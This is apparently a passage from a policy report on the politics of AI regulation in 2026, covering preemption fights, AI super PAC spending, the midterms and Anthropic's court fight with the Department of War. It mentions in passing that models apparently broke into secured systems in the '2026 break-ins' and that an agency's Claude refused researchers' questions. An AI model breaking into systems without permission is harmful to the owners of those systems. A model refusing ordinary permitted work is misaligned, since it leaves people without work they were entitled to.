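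OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate AI, while Anthropic supports state laws such as California's and New York's, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Fiefia replied that a freeze could prevent states from dealing with new risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

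Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. A federal ceiling gives companies a reason to accept strict federal rules because it prevents states from imposing stricter ones. A floor gives them less reason, since they might still have to follow several stricter state laws. Each developer's response to Trahan's new version could therefore help show its priorities. A developer mainly concerned about safety could support the floor, while one that mainly wants uniform rules would probably oppose it.

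### Campaign money in 2026

The dispute over state laws also drew AI money into the midterm elections. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. The largest network favoring a single, light national standard is Leading the Future. Federal filings show it had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

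Public First backs candidates who want stricter oversight. Its political arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First reported spending more on the midterms than its rival, although Brendan Steinhauser, who leads an AI safety advocacy group, told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. The spending figures and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

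| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but it supported many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won anyway. Public First took on harder races, and its winners included Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. In June the two networks took opposite sides in a Democratic congressional primary in New York over Alex Bores, the architect of the RAISE Act. Bores lost, even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

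Helping a candidate win does not guarantee that the candidate will support a super PAC's donors on AI policy. Leading the Future's advertisements often discuss the economy or immigration without mentioning AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Such advertisements may help a candidate win, but they don't publicly commit the candidate to a position on AI. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

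Money may matter more as a warning to politicians who have not yet taken a side. A legislator who saw Bores lose might avoid sponsoring a similar bill, and election results would not show that effect. However, the campaign against Bores also hurt Leading the Future, because OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. This suggests that a company's staff can restrain its leaders' political spending as well as its releases.

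Companies that want to stop a bill need fewer allies than those that want to pass one. A federal AI law must pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto it. Leading the Future can therefore block a bill by keeping a few legislators undecided, while Anthropic and Public First need a broad majority to pass the rules they want.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

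Large companies may support safety rules because the rules keep out competitors, as FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suspects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that when lawmakers who know little about AI legislate hastily, they turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests in the result.

The usual reply is that frontier AI laws exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the June draft placed its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that builds products on someone else's model would fall well below both thresholds.

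This reply works for small start-ups but less well for a company trying to catch up with the leaders. Suppose that complying with a law costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, but only 0.02% for one with $50 billion. A legislature could reduce this disadvantage by raising requirements gradually as a company grows, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model. When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom similarly warned that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

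The companies' own behaviour also casts some doubt on the charge that they seek regulation to limit competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if it protected the largest developers from competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. In Wei and colleagues' study, only three interviews discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, while most raised the danger that companies would get weak rules or none.

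One of those three experts doubted that developers were seeking such barriers, since they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That was in early 2024. The leading companies have since done so and now have more to protect. Another expert argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is still strong, since very few companies can afford to compete at the frontier even without safety rules.

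A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to meet the same standard. This version of the charge fits the recent laws better. SB 53 requires relatively little new from a developer that already publishes a safety framework, and a federal ceiling at the same level would prevent states from requiring more of that developer.

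## Elections, ideology and what governments want

Lobbying is easier when officials already want what the lobbyists are asking for. Some of these goals come with the job. Ministers and legislators of every party need to win elections, attract investment and protect the powers of their offices. The rest come from a party's ideology, meaning its beliefs about markets, government and danger. Those goals change when a different party takes office.

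If the incentives of office shape a government's position on AI, a new governing party should end up with a position fairly close to its predecessor's, and a government may change course mid-term because its incentives have changed. If ideology shapes the position, it should change mainly when power changes hands. Developers can hope to outlast a government that opposes them for ideological reasons, but if the opposition comes from the incentives of office, the next government will face many of the same ones.

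### What voters reward

Frequent elections give politicians a reason to neglect dangers that may not arrive until they have left office, a problem known as electoral short-termism. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for it in the way the US government deals with floods, storms and earthquakes, where it can either prepare in advance or pay for relief afterwards. They compared federal spending and disaster damage in the country's 3,141 counties (except those in Alaska) with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. In simplified form, they estimated

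*V* = *c* + *y* + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*R* + *β*₃*P* + *β*₄*V*₋₁

where *V* is the vote share of the president's party in a county and *V*₋₁ is its share at the previous election. *D*, *R* and *P* are the logarithms of damage, relief and preparedness spending per person over the previous three years. The term *c* removes lasting differences between counties, and *y* removes national conditions such as a recession. The estimates therefore show whether the president's party did better in places where the government had recently spent more.

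Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 a person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000. The study found that preparedness spending, on things like flood control and hurricane planning, had no significant effect on the vote. Yet each dollar of it prevented an average of $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

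Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded disaster relief only when it was paid directly to individuals, not when it met shared needs such as clearing debris. Despite the paper's title, impatience doesn't seem to explain these results. The effects were similar when only the last year's spending was counted, and voters did not reward preparedness projects even when they started and finished within a single presidential term. A rule requiring safety tests for AI models pays nobody directly, so it might win few votes even if the danger were only a year away.

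Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't value disaster prevention. In their national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and respondents favoured candidates who offered it. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may not hear about prevention, because relief follows a newsworthy disaster and preparation doesn't. Politicians may also misread the public. In a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor that the paper cites, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

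If Gilens and colleagues are right, publicity could make AI safety rules popular before any catastrophe happens, and the break-ins of 2026 attracted plenty of publicity. Safety rules also cost a government less than flood defences do, because companies and their customers pay most of the cost. But we can't assume the $15 return applies to AI. Floods happen often enough for researchers to measure how much damage preparation prevents, and nobody has a similar record for catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

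### Investment and rivalry between offices

Voters respond more reliably to the economy. Healy and Malhotra cite a large body of research in which voters re-elected governments in good economic times and removed them in bad ones. That gives any governing party a reason to protect AI investment, whatever it thinks about the technology's dangers. The same incentive can work against developers when their investments raise household bills. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the US Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November 2026 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres, which house the computers for AI. Senators of both parties evidently want the investment without the higher bills, and they can pursue both aims without taking a view on whether the models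 are safe.

Officials also compete with each other for authority over AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", while Representative Ted Lieu's bill would give shutdown powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants a new independent agency. These choices also affect who in Congress supervises the work.

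Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker in January 2027, said in October that he had not ruled out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the panel to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI but lost the Democratic leadership contest to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea. This kind of rivalry can hurt a developer if several committees investigate the same incident, or help it if they block each other's bills.

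### Five outlooks with supporters on both sides

Vice President JD Vance argued for acceleration and free markets at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," he said (Whittlestone, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*). He said restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). Five months later the White House's AI Action Plan called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Many company leaders and investors agree. Cédric O of the French developer Mistral warned in 2023 that the costs of the EU's AI Act "could kill Mistral", and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz helped fund the campaign for a light national standard. People with this outlook may accept quick inspections, but they usually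 oppose compulsory delay.

People who want to guard against catastrophe favour delay, though they disagree about how much. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without permission, which some models arguably showed in the break-ins of 2026. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Dario Amodei and the company staff who signed the July statement share much of the fear behind these bills. But Amodei rejects a general pause, and Khanna's bill would stop work that is reportedly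 the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus.

A third outlook, common in labour and anti-monopoly politics, focuses on who gains from AI and who controls it. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposes a fund to retrain workers, and he has worked with Republican Senator Mike Rounds on a commission to find ways to support people whose jobs AI changes. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson made the anti-monopoly case when he called for deep suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Smaller developers have their own reasons to agree. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, for example, objected to letting a few companies write the rules. This outlook fits well with outside oversight but badly with a delay that the largest companies arrange among themselves.

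National-security conservatives want the United States to stay ahead of China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI that could "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". OpenAI's 2025 warning about the Chinese Communist Party used similar reasoning. But this outlook can conflict with business interests. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers in China, although none had shipped. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the records, and members of both parties now want tighter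 limits. On this issue Amodei, who wants to keep export controls, is closer to those members than to Nvidia or the administration.

Concern for civil liberties can be a reason to restrain either companies or governments. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz attacked an AI policy nonprofit over its safety standards, which he linked to censorship about race and gender under Biden. Democrats have signalled that they will examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, and Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. People who fear government censorship may oppose giving officials access to models before release, while those more worried about surveillance may want outsiders to inspect how the government uses AI.

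People in both government and industry hold these outlooks, so an official can have more in common with a chief executive than with a colleague. The outlooks also cross party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have jointly proposed a law that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies that build and operate the agents.

### When positions changed

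The influence of ideology is clearest in the fate of President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Kraus explains that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. The AI Action Plan accordingly recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risks. Yet in June 2026 Trump signed his own order creating a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine models before release, so he apparently did not object to all government knowledge of what developers were building.

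In Europe, positions changed without a matching change of party. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, still under President Emmanuel Macron, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and calling for self-regulation. In the meantime, ChatGPT had appeared and Mistral, a French company, had raised €105 million. France then called its Paris summit the "AI Action Summit", whereas the first in the series, held in Britain in 2023, had been the "AI Safety Summit". Kraus notes that France was planning the event well before Trump's election, so his influence can't be the whole explanation.

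Britain's policy is even harder to explain by ideology. A Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute, and a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit, adding that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Before the 2024 election, Labour had also promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. Once in office, its ministers published a plan for using AI to promote growth, but the UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one. Labour's beliefs seem to have had less effect on government priorities than being in office had on Labour's, although the institute kept testing models for dangerous capabilities under its new name.

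The US institute also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Earlier that year, Trump had issued an order describing plans to use tariffs against foreign measures that harmed American companies. American ideology therefore gave British and European officials an incentive to avoid strict AI rules, which could now put their exports at risk.

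The EU has since postponed part of its AI Act. A law in force since 27 July 2026 moves the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Pressure had been building since the first half of 2025, when Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the act's rollout and the European Commission withdrew a planned law on AI liability. The postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending, and the act's separate duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect. The delay is therefore better evidence that European governments worry about competitiveness than that they have stopped worrying about catastrophe.

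Individual politicians have changed their positions too. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed one of the main state AI laws in 2024 but supported a federal moratorium on such laws by the following summer. Trump moved the other way. CBS News and the Associated Press reported that he said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Within days he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies and, on 4 October, announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vance (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

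Trump probably changed position because of the summer's break-ins and an election a month away, since his ideology is unlikely to have changed in a week. Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at a British think tank, had anticipated something like this. She urged advocates to prepare legislation while governments were uninterested, so that it would be ready if an incident revived their concern. Disaster policy follows a similar pattern, in which politicians are rewarded for responding to damage.

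The task force commits Trump to a 120-day study but not to any delay, so it contradicts his remark about brakes less than it seems to. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, about a month after Democrats take control of Congress.

These cases suggest that incentives explain more of the changes than which party is in power. Ideology seems to matter most in deciding which harms count as "AI safety". For example, the Trump administration and the British institute both dropped bias from their work on AI risks, but both governments still test models for security threats.

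### What voters in each party want

American voters disagree less about AI safety than one might expect from their politicians' arguments. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 15 and 16 September about whether they prioritised safety or innovation in AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a nationally representative August survey of 1,000 adults that asked about data centres.

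| Answer | Survey | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises safety over innovation | *Trump and AI* | 76% | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Thinks Trump prioritises innovation | *Trump and AI* | 55% | 63% | 60% | 42% |
| Approves of Trump's handling of AI | *Trump and AI* | 19% | 4% | 15% | 40% |
| Opposes data centres in their community | Talking Points Memo | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |

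Democrats and Republicans are seven points apart on safety, but 36 points apart on Trump's handling of AI. The second question probably measures opinions of Trump as much as opinions of his policy. Even so, fewer than half of Republicans approve of his handling of AI, while 77% approve of his performance as president.

Survey respondents can favor safety without giving anything up, and support falls when the question mentions a pause. In a CNBC poll reported in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and only 27% preferred a pause. About a quarter of midterm voters consider themselves MAGA, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Many Republicans may therefore want safe AI but oppose delaying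 its deployment, a position close to the administration's.

AI also competes with other concerns for voters' attention. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports on a September survey by Navigator Research in which only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority. That was more than twice the share in December 2025, but far below the share for jobs or the cost of living. Many people trusted neither party to deal with AI. A party that gained their trust could win votes, but politicians would still lose fewer votes by neglecting AI than by neglecting inflation.

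### The November 2026 midterms

On 3 November Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives to the Republicans' 173, and took the Senate by 56 to 44. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all of which Republicans had held for many years, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Across the country, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres or related construction.

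In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. This figure may overstate concern about AI itself, because it combines two levels of importance and two subjects, and voters could call several other issues major factors too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes the subject of its own exit poll as "AI data centers" and adds that they weren't voters' most crucial issue. A voter thinking about a data centre being built near home may have had no opinion about frontier models.

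The August survey supports this interpretation. When researchers asked people why they opposed data centres, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. People were reacting mostly to harms they could see or expenses they expected to pay themselves, much as voters in Healy and Malhotra's study rewarded payments they received themselves. A politician can therefore satisfy these voters by limiting data centres, without adopting any long-term safety policy. Such limits may slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but they don't require a developer to show that a model is safe before training resumes.

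AI may still have helped Democrats. Among opponents of data centres in the August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, although this doesn't prove that the issue changed anyone's vote. Other issues clearly mattered more. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and described economic frustration as a main cause of Republican losses. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten said they wanted their vote to express opposition to Trump (Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026)).

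The new majority has no common position on delaying AI development. Sanders, Casar and Khanna would stop some kinds of development in advance, and El-Sayed would ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, a new House member from Michigan who campaigned mainly against local data centres, wants a pause in AI development. More senior Democrats mostly emphasise oversight. Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead in testing and verifying models. Senator Maria Cantwell wants developers to report serious incidents promptly, including loss of control over AI agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would reportedly add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Scott Wiener has a plan for independently verified safety standards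 and fines for companies that violate them.

Some Republicans want parts of the same programme. Nathaniel Moran of Texas and two Democrats will chair a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Outside Congress, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for mandatory incident reports and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Companies that use AI but don't build it could be harmed by a failure without sharing in the developer's profits.

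Democrats will need Republican help to pass most of these proposals. They are four votes short of the 60 that a bill usually needs in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would be 11 votes short of overriding him in the Senate and up to 31 short in the House. A ban on superintelligence is unlikely to attract that many Republicans. Incident reports and independent audits have a better chance because they already have supporters in both parties and because OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted state laws that require incident reports.

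## Governments as military customers

The US military already relies on frontier models, although Congress has yet to agree on rules for them. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, has used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. A government that buys a model still wants it to be safe, but also wants it soon and with few limits on its use.

### What each side gains from a military contract

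A defence ministry gains most from a model while its adversaries have nothing as good, so it has more reason than most public bodies to dislike delays. Limits on use are also a nuisance to the ministry, even if it has no plan to break them, because commanders can't know in advance what they will need.

A developer that sells to the military gets revenue, a security clearance and a powerful customer. A ministry that depends on a model has reason to oppose any rule that would end its access. But military work can damage a developer's reputation and upset its staff. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its dispute with the Department of War, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

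Unlike most customers, a dissatisfied government can do more than stop buying. It can also use its legal powers against a supplier, and so threaten losses far larger than its own purchases. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That averages at most $100 million a year, or about 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2025 rate and 0.2% at its 2026 rate. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it in 2026 could cost it billions of dollars that year, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer willing to give up $100 million for a principle might still yield to a threat of losing billions.

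### The contract and its two limits

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

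These limits existed only as written terms. The California court found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

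In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing a new deployment, the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. He objected to mass surveillance partly because AI had made new kinds possible that existing laws did not address.

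The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about who would decide how Claude could be used if those intentions changed than about any planned operation.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused in a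 public statement on 26 February. He had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to military work. He made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws.

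Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the official justification, a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, and he counted the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

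The government later abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Its remaining, narrower concern was that Anthropic might train unwanted behaviour into a future version. Other parts of the government seemed unconcerned. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency, part of the department, reportedly began using it.

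### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The results depended largely on how the two statutes define a supply-chain risk.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
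| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Why the court thought the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Status in late November | Permanent injunction against it | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

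In the appeals court, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the act covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but he read the act as applying regardless of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

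Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the court's majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly claimed that a military operation would violate its terms. RedState reports that press accounts in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

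Both incidents look less serious in the California court's account. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in it. Still, a commander could reasonably worry about a supplier whose executives asked such questions during an operation.

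The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without provoking retaliation, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Judge Rita Lin in California noted that the first threat of a designation came after the dispute reached the press, and that the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement.

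The timing can't settle this, because Amodei rejected the contract term and criticised the government's position in the same statement. Michael's memo is better evidence. It supports Lin because it lists Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for distrust. But the department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons and surveillance in January, so criticism alone had not been enough to make it act.

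The mixed result lets the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but not enforce the wider ban. Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain*. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

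### What other developers accepted

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. If the contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI follow his order, those companies gave the military wider permission than Anthropic did. But the order shows only what the department wanted, and the signed contracts may contain exceptions or technical safeguards.

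Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon that reportedly included a "safety layer". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, dismissed this as "safety theater" in an internal memo published by The Information. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken a customer from his company, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

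A technical safeguard could in principle do more than Anthropic's written limits, because it can stop a prohibited use that the developer would never hear about. However, the appeals court's reading of "manipulate" seems to cover such safeguards too. The government has conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. So if the ruling stands, the secretary could also designate other developers that train their models to refuse military tasks, and would have wide discretion in choosing among them.

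### Who should decide on military use

Hegseth's main argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei accepted much of this, writing that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

The best support for Hegseth comes from Michael, who says Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, officers might have had to wait for a company's permission in an emergency. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but the military could at least have planned around a fixed ban.

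The argument is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which even the California court said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. It also depends on "lawful" being an adequate limit. Where Congress has not foreseen what AI makes possible, a clause allowing all lawful uses lets the executive branch decide what to allow. A statute on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would let elected legislators decide instead, and it would bind every supplier.

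Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to let customers use its product in ways it considers unsafe or unaccountable. This argument is most persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a developer knows a lot about how its models fail. Two of the judges also raised the model's unpredictability in May, but they took it as support for the department. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

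The department feared that a defence system using Claude might fail to fire, while Anthropic feared that an autonomous weapon might fire at the wrong target. Both could happen if Claude is unpredictable. Unpredictability may be a reason to keep Claude out of critical systems altogether, but it is a poor reason to demand permission to use it in autonomous weapons. The department could reply that it tests each model itself and should be free to decide when one is ready.

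Anthropic has less expertise to offer on surveillance. Whether existing law protects Americans well enough is a political judgment, and nobody elected Amodei to make it. But he claimed only the power to withhold his company's product, not to forbid surveillance. This kind of refusal may not prevent anything if a competitor will supply the same capability. Suppliers could refuse together, but as with a joint slowdown, that might violate antitrust law.

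Refusing may also become more dangerous for companies. Henderson wrote that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Michael welcomed the ruling, saying it would keep private companies' opinions out of the chain of command.

The demand for unrestricted use is some evidence that governments manage long-term risk poorly, because Anthropic thought Claude was unsafe for autonomous weapons. But the department wanted permission and was not asking for a particular weapon. Anthropic's refusal is hard to explain as a calculation about revenue. The company risked far more than the contract was worth, even if refusing improved its reputation with recruits and some customers.

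### When the overseer is also the user

Michael was negotiating the department's purchase from Anthropic when he wrote the assessment that justified using the department's powers against the company. A negotiator has a reason to see a refusal to sell on his terms as a security risk. A separate office might have reached the same conclusion, but it could also have noticed that Anthropic had no way to interfere with a deployed model. The California court found that Anthropic could readily have cleared up the department's misunderstanding on this point if the department had asked.

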